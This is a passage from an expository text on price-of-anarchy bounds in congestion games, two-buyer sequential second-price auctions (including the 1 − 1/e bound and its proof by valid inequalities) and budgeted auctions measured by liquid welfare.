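A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the extra delay she causes the others. With a continuum of drivers it makes every equilibrium optimal, but here it is worse than no toll. The three-player game shows this if the delay on each h-road is doubled to twice its load. At the bad outcome a player has a delay of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and switching would reduce it to 2 + 6 = 8, so without tolls she would switch. The marginal-cost toll on a road with delay ax at load x is a(x − 1). She therefore pays 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 in tolls if she stays and 1 + 4 = 5 if she switches. Delay plus tolls is 13 either way, so the bad outcome becomes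 an equilibrium. Its total delay is 27, while the optimum is 9.

The best load-independent toll achieves most of the possible improvement, and it is simpler to run because it doesn't require measuring traffic. A toll that depends only on a road's own cost function and load can't achieve a price of anarchy below 2.012. Tolls that use information about the whole network can.

The same method applies to welfare if the inequalities are reversed. A designer assigns utilities to machines, such as sensors that choose which areas to cover, and wants every equilibrium of the resulting game to be good. Chandan and colleagues compared the optimal utilities with an obvious choice, giving each machine the total welfare as its utility, on 100,000 random welfare functions with diminishing returns. The optimal utilities raised the guaranteed fraction of the optimal welfare by a factor of 1.144 on average.

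### Costs with negative coefficients

The affine bounds all assume that aₑ and bₑ are non-negative. For aₑ this means that adding players never lowers the cost. The condition on bₑ is harder to justify, because bₑ is the cost at a load of zero, which no player experiences. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs one second for its first task and two for each later one, because it has to cool down in between. They model its cost as 2x − 1, which is positive and increasing at every load from 1 upwards but has a negative constant term. Negative constant terms also arise when engineers fit cost functions to data.

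Piliouras and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded if the class includes all affine costs that are positive and non-decreasing at loads of 1 or more. The program over resource types shows where the old proof fails. With non-negative coefficients, every cost function is a combination of x and 1, so a certificate has to work only for those two. The larger class also includes functions arbitrarily close to x − 1, for which the dual constraint is

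p·y(y − 1) + z·(x(x − 1) − yx) ≥ x(x − 1).

At (1, 1) this inequality becomes −z ≥ 0, so z must be zero. At (2, 1) it then becomes 0 ≥ 2, so no dual solution exists for any p.

The six-road game is an example when every road has cost x − 1 + δ, with 0 < δ ≤ 1. At the bad outcome each player's cost is δ + 2(1 + δ) = 2 + 3δ, and switching would not lower it, since her cost would then be (1 + δ) + (2 + δ) = 3 + 2δ. At the optimum her cost is 2δ. The ratio is therefore 3/2 + 1/δ, which is 5/2 at δ = 1 and grows without limit as δ approaches zero. With the cooling machine's cost of 2x − 1 on every road, the ratio is 7/2. For δ below 1 the players strictly prefer to stay, so the bad equilibrium does not depend on a tie and survives small changes in the costs.

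Piliouras and colleagues use an even smaller game with two players and two actions, A and B. If both players choose the same action, each has cost w + 1. If the first plays A and the second plays B, each has cost w, and if they do the reverse, each has cost 1. Both mismatched outcomes are equilibria, so the ratio is w, which can be any number above 1. If the players start from uniformly random mixed strategies and follow a standard learning rule, they rarely reach the worse equilibrium when w is large, and the expected cost of the outcome they reach is at most twice the optimum.

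This average is no more robust than the worst case. Subtracting almost 1 from every cost in the game doesn't change the players' choices or learning paths, but it brings the cost of the good outcome close to zero. The ratio of the expected cost to the optimum can therefore be made arbitrarily large.

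## Valid inequalities for two-buyer sequential auctions

In the congestion games above, all players move at once, so each equilibrium condition is linear in the unknown costs. When players move one after another, a player's best action also depends on what will happen later, which depends on the unknown values in a complicated way. Ahunbay and Vetta avoid this problem for two-buyer sequential auctions by deriving valid inequalities, which are linear inequalities that every equilibrium satisfies. Adding them to a simple linear program gives tight bounds on the price of anarchy.

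### The auction and its equilibrium

A seller sells T identical items one at a time, each by a second-price auction. The two buyers know each other's values and see the result of every round. Ian Gale and Mark Stegeman introduced this model in 2001. Buyer i values k items at Vᵢ(k), so her incremental value for the kth item is vᵢ(k) = Vᵢ(k) − Vᵢ(k − 1). Extra items never lower a buyer's total value, so incremental values are non-negative. A valuation is concave if each further item adds no more value than the one before.

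The state (x₁, x₂) records how many items each buyer has won so far. A buyer's forward utility uᵢ(x₁, x₂) is the profit she will make on the items still to be sold. It is zero once every item has been sold, and backward induction gives the earlier values.

In a single second-price auction, a buyer does best to bid what winning is worth to her. Here, winning the next item brings its incremental value but also changes the rest of the auction. Buyer 1 therefore bids

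b₁(x₁, x₂) = v₁(x₁ + 1) + u₁(x₁ + 1, x₂) − u₁(x₁, x₂ + 1),

and buyer 2's bid has the same form. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, which determines the forward utilities at this state. If the bids tie, it makes no difference to either buyer who wins, because the price is exactly the one at which each is indifferent.

Only these bids survive repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies, which rules out the zero-welfare equilibria of second-price auctions described earlier.

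Suppose two items are for sale, buyer 1 values each at 10, and buyer 2 values his first at 5 and his second at 0.

| State | Buyer 1's bid | Buyer 2's bid | Outcome | Forward utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 5 | Buyer 1 wins and pays 5 | 5 and 0 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 0 | Buyer 1 wins and pays 0 | 10 and 0 |
| (0, 0) | 10 + 5 − 10 = 5 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 | Tie at a price of 5 | 10 and 0 |

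If buyer 2 wins the tie, welfare is 5 + 10 = 15. The optimum is 20, with both items going to buyer 1, so this equilibrium achieves 3/4 of the optimum. Buyer 1 bids only 5 for an item worth 10 to her because she gets the next one free if she loses. The same outcome can occur without a tie, since if buyer 2 valued his first item at 5.01, he would outbid her by 5.01 to 4.99.

Welfare is lost only because the buyers look ahead to later auctions. If both bid their incremental values, each item would go to the buyer with the higher incremental value, which maximises welfare when valuations are concave.

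### When one buyer should win everything

To find the worst case, Ahunbay and Vetta first discard rounds whose removal cannot make the auction more efficient. Suppose buyer 1 wins the first item and some optimal allocation also gives her at least one item. The first item then adds v₁(1) to both equilibrium and optimal welfare. Subtracting this amount from both cannot raise the ratio of equilibrium to optimal welfare, so the rest of the auction is at least as inefficient as the whole. The same argument works for buyer 2.

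Repeating this step leads either to a single item, which a second-price auction allocates efficiently, or to a round whose winner should get nothing more. In that round, the only optimal allocation gives all the remaining items to the other buyer. Call her buyer 1, let T be the number of items that remain, and let k < T be the number she actually wins. After scaling the optimal welfare to 1, the search for the worst auction becomes

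minimise v₁(1) + … + v₁(k) + v₂(1) + … + v₂(T − k)
subject to v₁(1) + … + v₁(T) = 1,
v₁(1) + … + v₁(l) + v₂(1) + … + v₂(T − l) ≤ 1 for l = 0, …, T − 1,
and all incremental values non-negative.

The variables are the incremental values. The second line of constraints ensures that no other division of the items does better than giving them all to buyer 1. For concave valuations, the program also requires vᵢ(j) ≥ vᵢ(j + 1).

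This program gives too weak a bound because it allows buyer 2 to win items that are worthless to him. If buyer 1 values every item at 1/T and buyer 2 values every item at zero, the objective is k/T, which is the minimum for concave valuations. With two items and k = 1, the minimum is 1/2, while the true value is 3/4. Without concavity, the minimum is zero, since all of buyer 1's value can come from the last item.

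Adding the exact equilibrium conditions is difficult because the bids depend on who would win in every state, including those the buyers never reach. The conditions are linear for a fixed list of winners, but each of the T(T + 1)/2 states in which an item is for sale (78 states for 12 items) has two possible winners. Ahunbay, Lucier and Vetta (2020), in *Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions with No Overbidding*, reduced the search to a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it for up to 12 items. A proof for every T needs inequalities that hold no matter who wins in each state.

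### Deriving the inequalities

The derivation starts with bounds on forward utilities. A buyer's bid is the price at which she is indifferent between winning and losing, and she never pays more than her bid. Her forward utility is therefore at least what it would be if she lost the current item. If we apply this repeatedly until no items remain, we find that forward utilities are never negative.

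Gale and Stegeman proved that prices never rise along an equilibrium path, which economists call the declining price anomaly. The last price is the smaller of two incremental values, so it is at least zero, and so are all the earlier prices. This isn't obvious, because a buyer who benefits from losing might bid less than zero. Since prices are never negative, a buyer's forward utility is at most the total value of the items she goes on to win.

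The next ingredient is an equation that connects the two buyers:

u₁(x₁, x₂) − u₂(x₁, x₂) = v₁(x₁ + 1) + u₁(x₁ + 1, x₂) − v₂(x₂ + 1) − u₂(x₁, x₂ + 1).

The equation follows from substituting the bids into the definition of forward utility. It is linear and is the same whichever buyer wins, so we don't need to know the winner in every state to use it.

Now let S(x₁, x₂) be the sum of buyer 2's forward utilities at the state (x₁, x₂) and at all the states that follow if buyer 1 wins every remaining item:

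S(x₁, x₂) = u₂(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₁ + 1, x₂) + … + u₂(T − x₂, x₂).

Adding up the equation over these states cancels most of buyer 1's forward utilities and leaves

S(x₁, x₂) = (T − x₁ − x₂)·v₂(x₂ + 1) − [v₁(x₁ + 1) + … + v₁(T − x₂)] + u₁(x₁, x₂) + S(x₁, x₂ + 1).

Buyer 1 ends up with k items, so u₁(x₁, x₂) is at most v₁(x₁ + 1) + … + v₁(k). Substituting this bound gives

S(x₁, x₂) ≤ (T − x₁ − x₂)·v₂(x₂ + 1) − [v₁(k + 1) + … + v₁(T − x₂)] + S(x₁, x₂ + 1).

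We can now follow the equilibrium path to its end, where S is zero. Whenever buyer 2 wins, the last inequality bounds S in terms of its value at the next state. Whenever buyer 1 wins, S loses only the term u₂(x₁, x₂), which is at most the total value of the items buyer 2 has yet to win. Suppose that buyer 2 already has ℓ items at the starting state. Adding up the steps, and using S ≥ 0, gives

Σᵢ [(T − i + 1)·v₂(i) − (v₁(k + 1) + … + v₁(T − i + 1))] ≥ 0,

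where i runs from ℓ + 1 to T − k. If buyer 1 already has some items at the starting state, the coefficients of v₂(i) are smaller than T − i + 1. Replacing them with T − i + 1 weakens the inequality slightly but makes it independent of the order in which the buyers win.

There is one such inequality for each ℓ from 0 to T − k − 1. Together they require buyer 2's values for the items he wins to be large enough compared with the values buyer 1 gives up.

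### Two items

For T = 2 and k = 1, the only valid inequality is 2v₂(1) ≥ v₁(2). The bids confirm it. If buyer 1 wins the first item, she also wins the second and pays v₂(1) for it. If she loses the first, she wins the second and pays v₂(2). Her first bid is therefore v₁(2) − v₂(1) + v₂(2), while buyer 2 bids v₂(1). He can win the first item only if

2v₂(1) ≥ v₁(2) + v₂(2).

The valid inequality drops v₂(2), which doesn't weaken the bound because v₂(2) can be zero in the worst case.

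The equilibrium welfare is v₁(1) + v₂(1), and we can write it as

v₁(1) + v₂(1) = (3/4)·[v₁(1) + v₁(2)] + (1/2)·[2v₂(1) − v₁(2)] + (1/4)·[v₁(1) − v₁(2)].

The first bracket is the optimal welfare, which is 1. The second is non-negative by the valid inequality, and the third is non-negative by concavity. Welfare is therefore at least 3/4, and the multipliers 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 are the dual certificate. The last two brackets are zero in the example with values (10, 10) and (5, 0), so that example attains the bound.

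Without concavity, the best multipliers are 1/2 on the optimal welfare and 1/2 on the valid inequality:

v₁(1) + v₂(1) = (1/2)·[v₁(1) + v₁(2)] + (1/2)·[2v₂(1) − v₁(2)] + (1/2)·v₁(1).

This proves a bound of 1/2, which the following example attains. Buyer 1 has values (0, 20), so she wants both items or nothing, and buyer 2 has values (10, 0). Each bids 10 for the first item. If buyer 2 wins the tie, the second item is worthless to both buyers, and welfare is 10 out of a possible 20.

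### The certificate for any number of items

For general T and k, Ahunbay and Vetta give the inequality for ℓ = 0 the multiplier y(0) = 1/T, and each later one the multiplier

y(ℓ) = 1/(T − ℓ) − 1/(T − ℓ + 1).

The term for item i appears in the inequalities for ℓ = 0, …, i − 1, so its total weight is y(0) + … + y(i − 1). The sum telescopes to 1/(T − i + 1), which exactly cancels the coefficient of v₂(i). The weighted sum of the inequalities is therefore

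v₂(1) + … + v₂(T − k) ≥ Σₘ (v₁(k + 1) + … + v₁(m))/m,

where m runs from k + 1 to T. The left side is buyer 2's share of the equilibrium welfare, and the right side depends only on buyer 1's values. Adding buyer 1's share gives

welfare ≥ a(1)·v₁(1) + … + a(T)·v₁(T),

with a(j) = 1 for j ≤ k and a(j) = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/T for j > k.

With three items and k = 1, for example, the valid inequalities are

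3v₂(1) + 2v₂(2) ≥ 2v₁(2) + v₁(3) and 2v₂(2) ≥ v₁(2).

Adding 1/3 of the first inequality to 1/6 of the second gives v₂(1) + v₂(2) ≥ (5/6)v₁(2) + (1/3)v₁(3). The weights a(j) are therefore 1, 5/6 and 1/3.

If buyer 1 values all items equally, at 1/T each, the bound on welfare is the average of the weights:

B = (1/T)·(k + Σⱼ j/(k + j)), where j runs from 1 to T − k.

The concavity constraints ensure that no other values for buyer 1 give a lower bound. Let c(i) be the amount by which a(1) + … + a(i) exceeds i·B. Rearranging the weighted sum gives

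Σⱼ a(j)·v₁(j) = B·[v₁(1) + … + v₁(T)] + Σᵢ c(i)·[v₁(i) − v₁(i + 1)],

where i runs from 1 to T − 1. The first bracket is 1, and concavity makes the others non-negative. The multipliers c(i) are non-negative as well. For i ≤ k, this is because B is at most 1. For larger i, the last T − i weights have an average of at most B, because the weights after the kth are decreasing and have an average of at most 1, while the first k are all 1. The first i weights therefore have an average of at least B. This completes the proof that welfare is at least B.

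All the other multipliers are zero. The proof uses neither the constraints on other allocations nor the concavity of buyer 2's valuation.

Since j/(k + j) = 1 − k/(k + j), the bound can also be written as

B = 1 − (k/T)·(1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/T).

If k = 0, then B = 1, so there is no loss when buyer 2 wins everything. Otherwise, the sum in brackets is at most ln(T/k). With α = k/T, the loss is therefore at most α·ln(1/α), which has its maximum of 1/e at α = 1/e. So every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 of the optimal welfare, for any number of items. The worst case approaches this limit when buyer 1 wins about 37% of the items she should win.

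| Items that buyer 1 should win | Number she wins in the worst case | Fraction of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.722 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.662 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.635 |

### Auctions that attain the bound

For every T and every k from 1 to T − 1, Ahunbay and Vetta construct an auction that attains B exactly. Buyer 1 values every item at 1. Buyer 2 has

v₂(j) = 1 − k/(T − j + 1)

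for the first T − k items and values any further items at zero. With three items and k = 1, multiplying all values by 6 gives (6, 6, 6) for buyer 1 and (4, 3, 0) for buyer 2. The bids tie at 4 in the first round and at 3 in the second, and buyer 2 wins both ties. Buyer 1 then gets the last item for free. Welfare is 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 out of a possible 18, or 0.722.

Buyer 1 would earn the same profit if she competed earlier. She could win all three items at a price of 4 each (3·2 = 6), the last two at 3 each (2·3 = 6), or only the last one for free (1·6 = 6). In the general auction, her profit is k whichever round she starts winning in, as long as she starts before buyer 2 has won T − k items and keeps winning from then on. Slightly higher values for buyer 2 would break the ties in his favour, so the example does not depend on a tie-breaking rule.

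### Valuations that are not concave

For general valuations, a much simpler certificate is enough. It gives the valid inequality for ℓ = 0 and the optimal welfare a multiplier of 1/T each. In that inequality, no coefficient of v₂ is larger than T, and every coefficient of v₁(k + 1), …, v₁(T) is at least 1. Dividing by T therefore gives

v₂(1) + … + v₂(T − k) ≥ (1/T)·[v₁(k + 1) + … + v₁(T)].

Adding the values of the k items that buyer 1 wins shows that welfare is at least 1/T.

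This bound is exact for every T. Suppose buyer 1 values all T items together at 1 and any smaller number at zero, while buyer 2 values one item at 1/T and gets nothing from further items. To win all T items, buyer 1 would have to pay 1/T in every round, leaving her no profit. The first round is a tie, and if buyer 2 wins it, welfare is 1/T instead of 1. With ten items, the guarantee is therefore only 10%, compared with 66% for concave valuations. A buyer who needs the whole set has to pay for the early items before she knows the price of the later ones, and losing any one round makes the items she has bought worthless.

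### Earlier proofs and the ban on overbidding

Bae, Beigman and colleagues claimed the bound of 1 − 1/e before it was correctly proved. Their 2008 paper, *Sequential Bandwidth and Power Auctions for Spectrum Sharing*, studied the two-buyer auction as a way for wireless transmitters to share bandwidth or power, but its proof of the bound contained an error. They offered a new proof in *On the efficiency of sequential auctions for spectrum sharing* (2009), and Ahunbay and colleagues later found an error in that one too.

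The second proof concerns auctions in which buyer 1 values every item equally and wins her items last. It is meant to show that if buyer 2's first value is below a given cap, the worst case always belongs to the family described above. The proof is by induction and assumes that once buyer 2 has won the first item, the rest of the auction is itself a worst case.

A small change to the three-item auction shows why this fails. Let buyer 1 have values (6, 6, 6) and buyer 2 have values (3.98, 3.03, 0), and set the cap at 3.98. The cap excludes the auction where buyer 2 has values (4, 3, 0), so the worst remaining member of the family has k = 2 and values (2, 0, 0) for buyer 2, with welfare 14 out of 18. But in the modified auction, buyer 2 still wins the first two items if he wins ties, and welfare is only 13.01.

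The rest of the auction after the first round would be a worst case if buyer 2's second value were exactly 3. He would then make no profit on his second item, so he would bid 3.98 in the first round and lose to buyer 1's bid of 4.04. Raising his second value to 3.03 gives him a profit of 0.06 on that item, which raises his first bid to 4.04. He needs this later profit to win the first round, so the rest of the auction cannot be a worst case.

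Buyer 2 bids 4.04 for an item that adds only 3.98 to his value. Overbidding can be much more extreme than this. Suppose ten items are for sale, buyer 1 values each at 1, and buyer 2 values each of the first nine at just under 1 and the tenth at zero. If buyer 1 waits, she gets the last item for free. If she wins any earlier item, she also wins all the later ones, but at almost 1 each. She therefore bids almost nothing at the start, and buyer 2 wins nine items very cheaply. But if he lost the first item, he would win none, so his first bid is almost 9.

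Ahunbay and colleagues consider such bids unrealistic because they are very risky. If buyer 1 wrongly believed that buyer 2 also valued the tenth item, buyer 2 would have no reason to wait, and buyer 1 could pay far more than the items are worth to him. They therefore assume that nobody bids more than the incremental value of the current item, and prove that the price of anarchy is exactly 1 − 1/e under this assumption.

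The assumption makes the proof easier because it gives buyer 1 a safe plan. She can let buyer 2 win until m items remain, and then outbid him on all of them at a price of at most v₂(T − m + 1). If her best plan of this kind is to win k items, then planning to win a larger number m can't earn her more, which implies

m·v₂(T − m + 1) ≥ v₁(k + 1) + … + v₁(m).

Dividing the inequality for each m by m and adding over all m from k + 1 to T gives the same lower bound on buyer 2's total value as the linear program's certificate. With overbidding, individual inequalities can fail even though their sum still holds. In the modified three-item auction, the inequality for m = 3 fails because 3·3.98 = 11.94 < 12, but buyer 2's total value is 3.98 + 3.03 = 7.01, above the required 4 + 3 = 7.

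The no-overbidding theorem therefore doesn't cover the equilibrium that backward induction gives. A ban on overbidding can also change who wins. In the modified auction, buyer 2 could bid at most 3.98 in the first round, and buyer 1 would win all three items. Ahunbay and Vetta's linear program gives the same bound of 1 − 1/e without restricting the bids.

### More than two buyers

The proof does not carry over directly to three or more buyers, because a buyer who loses a round may care which rival wins it. The value of winning is then no longer a single number, and the equation that links two buyers' forward utilities no longer applies. Prices can also rise, as Prebet, Narayan and Vetta (2019) show in *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions*, although this was extremely rare in their experiments. The price of anarchy for identical items and three or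 more buyers appears to be an open problem.

Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis (2013) report in *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* that when different items are sold in sequential first-price auctions to bidders with diminishing returns, the welfare loss can grow with the number of items even if the number of bidders is fixed. By contrast, *Risk-Free Bidding in Complement-Free Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) shows that if such bidders simply ignore the future and bid their incremental values in a sequence of second-price auctions, they achieve at least half the optimal welfare, although these bids need not form an equilibrium.

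### Congestion games played in sequence

Linear programs can also find the worst equilibrium of a congestion game in which players choose one after another and see all earlier choices. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every player chooses optimally in every situation that could arise, given how later players will respond. The sequential price of anarchy compares the worst outcome of such an equilibrium with the optimum.

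de Jong and Uetz (2019), in *The sequential price of anarchy for affine congestion games with few players*, give an example with two players and three resources, which cost 1, 1 and 2 times their loads. Player 1 chooses between the first two resources, and player 2 between the last two. At the optimum, player 1 takes the first resource and player 2 takes the second, for a total cost of 2. But player 1 would also pay 1 on the second resource if player 2 avoided it. Player 2 is willing to do so, since sharing it would cost him 2, the same as using the third resource alone. The total cost is then 3, so the ratio is 3/2. A proof by hand shows that no affine game with two players has a higher ratio.

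Smoothness arguments don't apply directly to these games, because the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. In *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Atomic Congestion Games*, de Jong and Uetz report examples in which a player's equilibrium action would be strictly dominated in the simultaneous-move game.

For three players, they use a linear program whose variables are the resource costs. Only a few actions matter in a worst case:

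- Player 1 needs two actions, one for the optimum and one for the equilibrium.
- Player 2 needs three, which are his optimal action and a best response to each of player 1's two actions.
- Player 3 needs seven, which are her optimal action and a best response to each of the six situations she could face.

Resources that belong to exactly the same actions can be merged, so one resource for each non-empty set of the 12 actions is enough, or 4,095 in all. The best action in each situation can be fixed in advance, unlike in the auction, because the actions are only labels until the program chooses the costs. With these choices fixed, the equilibrium conditions are linear. The optimal value is 1039/488 ≈ 2.13.

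| Players | All move at once | Players move in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.65 |

With four players, the same construction would need 2⁵⁵ − 1 resources, and De Jong and Uetz report only a lower bound of 2.55. A later thesis by Joran van den Bosse gives the exact value, about 2.65. Moving in sequence therefore improves the worst case with two or three players but worsens it with four. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ratio can grow in proportion to √n for n players, even if all players have the same origin and destination.

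Players of different sizes make the problem harder, because the program gives an answer only for one fixed pair of sizes at a time. To find a general formula for two players, van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter (2022), in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, solved the program in exact fractions for many pairs of sizes. They often chose prime numbers so that common factors would not cancel and hide the pattern. They then guessed formulas for the worst game and its dual certificate, and checked them with algebra. If each player pays in proportion to her size, and the sizes are w₁ and w₂, the sequential price of anarchy is

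1 + w₁w₂/(w₁² + w₂²).

This is largest, at 3/2, when the players are equal in size. If the players move at the same time, the worst case is about 2.04, occurring when one player is about 27% larger than the other.

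## Auctions with budgets: linear programs over equilibrium averages

So far we have assumed that bidders can afford to pay what they bid, but advertisers often can't. They set a budget for a campaign and leave the bidding to an automated agent that has to stay within it. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that such agents manage more than 80% of online advertising traffic. Buyers of government bonds, carbon allowances and radio spectrum also face spending limits.

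Kroll and colleagues prove guarantees for bidders with budgets using a linear program that has only four variables per bidder, each an average over the equilibrium. Their guarantees are exact for eight of the nine combinations of auction format and valuations they study. Their bounds are inverse ratios, so a bound of 2 means every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimum.

### Deviations that a bidder cannot afford

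A bidder with a small budget may be unable to afford the deviation used in a smoothness proof, such as the random bid of up to 63% of her value in a first-price auction. Whether she can afford it depends on the other bids, which determine how often she wins and, in some formats, the price she pays.

With budgets, value minus payment also no longer describes a bidder's preferences. In the simplest model, which Roughgarden and colleagues describe, a bidder who pays more than their budget has a utility of −∞. The usual proofs rely on utility being value minus payment when they add the seller's revenue to the bidders' utilities.

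In Kroll and colleagues' model, bidder i chooses a random bid to maximise her expected value minus her expected payment, provided that her expected payment is at most her budget Bᵢ. This is a natural model for a campaign of many small auctions, where low payments in some can offset a high payment in another. A coarse correlated equilibrium is now a distribution of bids that keeps every bidder within her budget on average, and under which no bidder could earn more on average by switching to a random bid that she chooses in advance and can afford on average.

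The definition has to mention random bids explicitly. Without budgets, a random bid earns an average of what fixed bids earn, so it can't be profitable if no fixed bid is. With budgets, this argument fails because a random bid can sometimes exceed the budget and still meet it on average. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 1, each has a budget of 1, both bid 1 in a first-price auction, and the second bidder wins ties. The first bidder can't afford any fixed bid that wins. But if she bids 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, she pays 1 on average and earns (10 − 2)/2 = 4. Bids of 1 from both bidders are therefore a pure Nash equilibrium but not a mixed one.

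### Liquid welfare

Ordinary welfare is a poor benchmark when bidders have budgets. Suppose bidder 1 values an item at 100 but has a budget of 1, while bidder 2 values it at 10 and has no budget limit. Welfare is highest if bidder 1 always wins, but she has no way to show with her money that she values the item more. Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, note that no better approximation of the optimal welfare than a factor equal to the number of bidders is possible. They propose liquid welfare instead, which counts a bidder's value only up to her budget:

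liquid welfare = Σᵢ min{expected value of bidder i, Bᵢ}.

In the example, liquid welfare is 1 if bidder 1 always wins and 10 if bidder 2 always wins. A lottery that gives the item to bidder 1 with probability 1/100 and to bidder 2 otherwise raises it to 10.9. Bidder 1's expected value is then 1, which already equals her budget, and bidder 2 contributes 9.9.

The optimum therefore has to include lotteries, because otherwise an equilibrium could have higher liquid welfare. With n bidders who each value the item at n and have a budget of 1, any fixed winner gives a liquid welfare of 1, while choosing the winner uniformly at random gives n.

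Capping the expected value rather than the value in each outcome also matters. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (Azar, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) caps the value in each outcome and forbids any single payment above the budget. Under those rules, the price of anarchy of simultaneous first-price auctions can grow in proportion to the number of bidders, even at mixed Nash equilibria with additive values.

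Syrgkanis and Tardos had already extended smoothness to bidders with budgets, but they proved only that the ordinary welfare of an equilibrium is at least a fraction of the optimal liquid welfare. If bidder 1 wins in the example, she adds 100 to ordinary welfare but at most 1 to liquid welfare, so their guarantee doesn't limit the loss of liquid welfare.

### The program

Nadav and Roughgarden's program has the probabilities of the outcomes as variables and one linear condition for each deviation. This is a problem when bidders have budgets, because a bidder may be able to afford a deviation against one distribution of bids but not against another, so the list of conditions would change with the variables. Bilò's programs, whose variables are the parameters of the players' costs, also assume that every action is always available.

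Kroll and colleagues instead fix an equilibrium and an optimal lottery, and record four averages for each bidder:

- **Lᵢ** is her liquid value at the equilibrium.
- **Pᵢ** is her expected payment.
- **Mᵢ** is her expected willingness to pay, meaning the most that her bid could have cost her, given what she won. In a first-price auction this is simply her payment. In a second-price auction it is her own winning bid.
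- **Dᵢ** is her expected charge, which measures the competing bids she would displace by taking her share of the optimum. For a single item, it is the probability that the optimal lottery gives her the item times the expected highest competing bid.

Her liquid value in the optimum, Vᵢ, is a constant, and these constants add up to the optimal liquid welfare OPT. The program is

minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ
subject to Lᵢ ≥ Vᵢ for every bidder whose expected value reaches her budget,
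Lᵢ ≥ λVᵢ − μDᵢ + Pᵢ for every other bidder,
Lᵢ ≥ Mᵢ ≥ Pᵢ for every bidder,
(μ/λ)·Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ κ·Σᵢ Pᵢ + ν·Σᵢ Mᵢ,
and all variables non-negative.

The numbers λ, μ, κ and ν depend on the auction format. They may also differ between bidders, but this matters only for the uniform price auction below. With ten bidders, the program has 40 variables, regardless of how many bids each bidder can choose from.

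The first constraint covers bidders whose expected value is at least their budget. Such a bidder has Lᵢ = Bᵢ, and Vᵢ is at most Bᵢ, so she already contributes as much as she could in the optimum and the proof needs no deviation for her.

Any other bidder's liquid value is her full expected value, which equals her expected utility plus her expected payment Pᵢ. At an equilibrium, her expected utility is at least what she would get from any affordable deviation. If some affordable deviation gives her at least λVᵢ − μDᵢ, adding Pᵢ gives the second constraint. Kroll and colleagues call the existence of such deviations budget-feasible semi-smoothness. The deviation may depend on the distribution of the other bids, which a bidder at a coarse correlated equilibrium knows, but not on the bids actually drawn.

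A bidder never pays more than her willingness to pay, so Mᵢ ≥ Pᵢ. She also stays within her budget and, because she could opt out, doesn't pay more than her expected value, so Lᵢ ≥ Pᵢ. In first-price auctions, Mᵢ = Pᵢ, so Lᵢ ≥ Mᵢ. In second-price auctions, Lᵢ ≥ Mᵢ is an extra assumption that rules out overbidding.

The last constraint links the bidders. High competing bids make deviations unattractive, but somebody has to submit those bids and, in a first-price auction, pay for them. For a single item sold at first price, every competing bid is at most the winning bid, and the probabilities in the optimal lottery add up to at most 1. The charges therefore total at most the revenue:

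Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ Σᵢ Pᵢ.

This is the linking constraint with κ = μ/λ and ν = 0.

### The bound on the optimum

To bound OPT, rearrange the second constraint as

Vᵢ ≤ (Lᵢ − Pᵢ)/λ + (μ/λ)·Dᵢ.

Add this over the bidders below their budgets, and add Vᵢ ≤ Lᵢ over the others. The linking constraint then replaces the charges by payments, which gives

OPT ≤ Σ Lᵢ (bidders at their budgets) + Σ (Lᵢ − Pᵢ)/λ (other bidders) + κ·Σ Pᵢ + ν·Σ Mᵢ (all bidders).

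A bidder at her budget contributes Lᵢ + κPᵢ + νMᵢ to the right side. Since Pᵢ and Mᵢ are at most Lᵢ, this is at most (1 + κ + ν)·Lᵢ.

Any other bidder contributes Lᵢ/λ + (κ − 1/λ)·Pᵢ + νMᵢ. Replacing Mᵢ by Lᵢ leaves an expression that is linear in Pᵢ, so it is largest when Pᵢ is either 0 or Lᵢ. The two cases give (1/λ + ν)·Lᵢ and (κ + ν)·Lᵢ. The optimum is therefore at most

max{1/λ + ν, κ + ν + 1}

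times the equilibrium's liquid welfare. If bidders pay their own bids, Mᵢ = Pᵢ and the first term improves to 1/λ. If nobody has a budget, the "+1" disappears.

The "+1" arises because a bidder at her budget enters the sum twice. Her liquid value must cover her share of the optimum, and her payments must account for the bids that keep other bidders from deviating.

### Making a deviation affordable

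The remaining step is to find deviations that the bidder can afford. Kroll and colleagues start from an ordinary smoothness deviation for obtaining some allocation, and require that it cost no more on average than the allocation's expected value E. If E exceeds the budget, the bidder plays the deviation with probability q = Vᵢ/E and otherwise opts out.

Suppose a bidder has a value of 10 and a budget of 4, and considers a deviation meant to win the item for certain. The deviation costs at most 10 on average, so playing it with probability 4/10 costs at most 4 on average.

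In general, the diluted deviation costs at most q·E = Vᵢ, which is within the budget. Its expected utility is at least

q·(λE − μDᵢ) = λVᵢ − qμDᵢ ≥ λVᵢ − μDᵢ,

as the program requires. Dilution reduces the guaranteed utility, but only in line with the cap on her value. So for each new format, it is enough to prove one smoothness inequality with this limit on payments and to check the linking constraint.

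### First-price auctions

The random bid from the earlier smoothness proof has a more general form, in which a bidder with value v draws her bid x from the density μ/(v − x) on the interval from 0 to (1 − e^(−1/μ))v. If the highest competing bid is p, the same calculation as before shows that her expected utility is at least

μ(1 − e^(−1/μ))v − μp.

So λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ)), and κ = μ/λ = 1/(1 − e^(−1/μ)). The bidder never bids above her value, so the dilution step applies.

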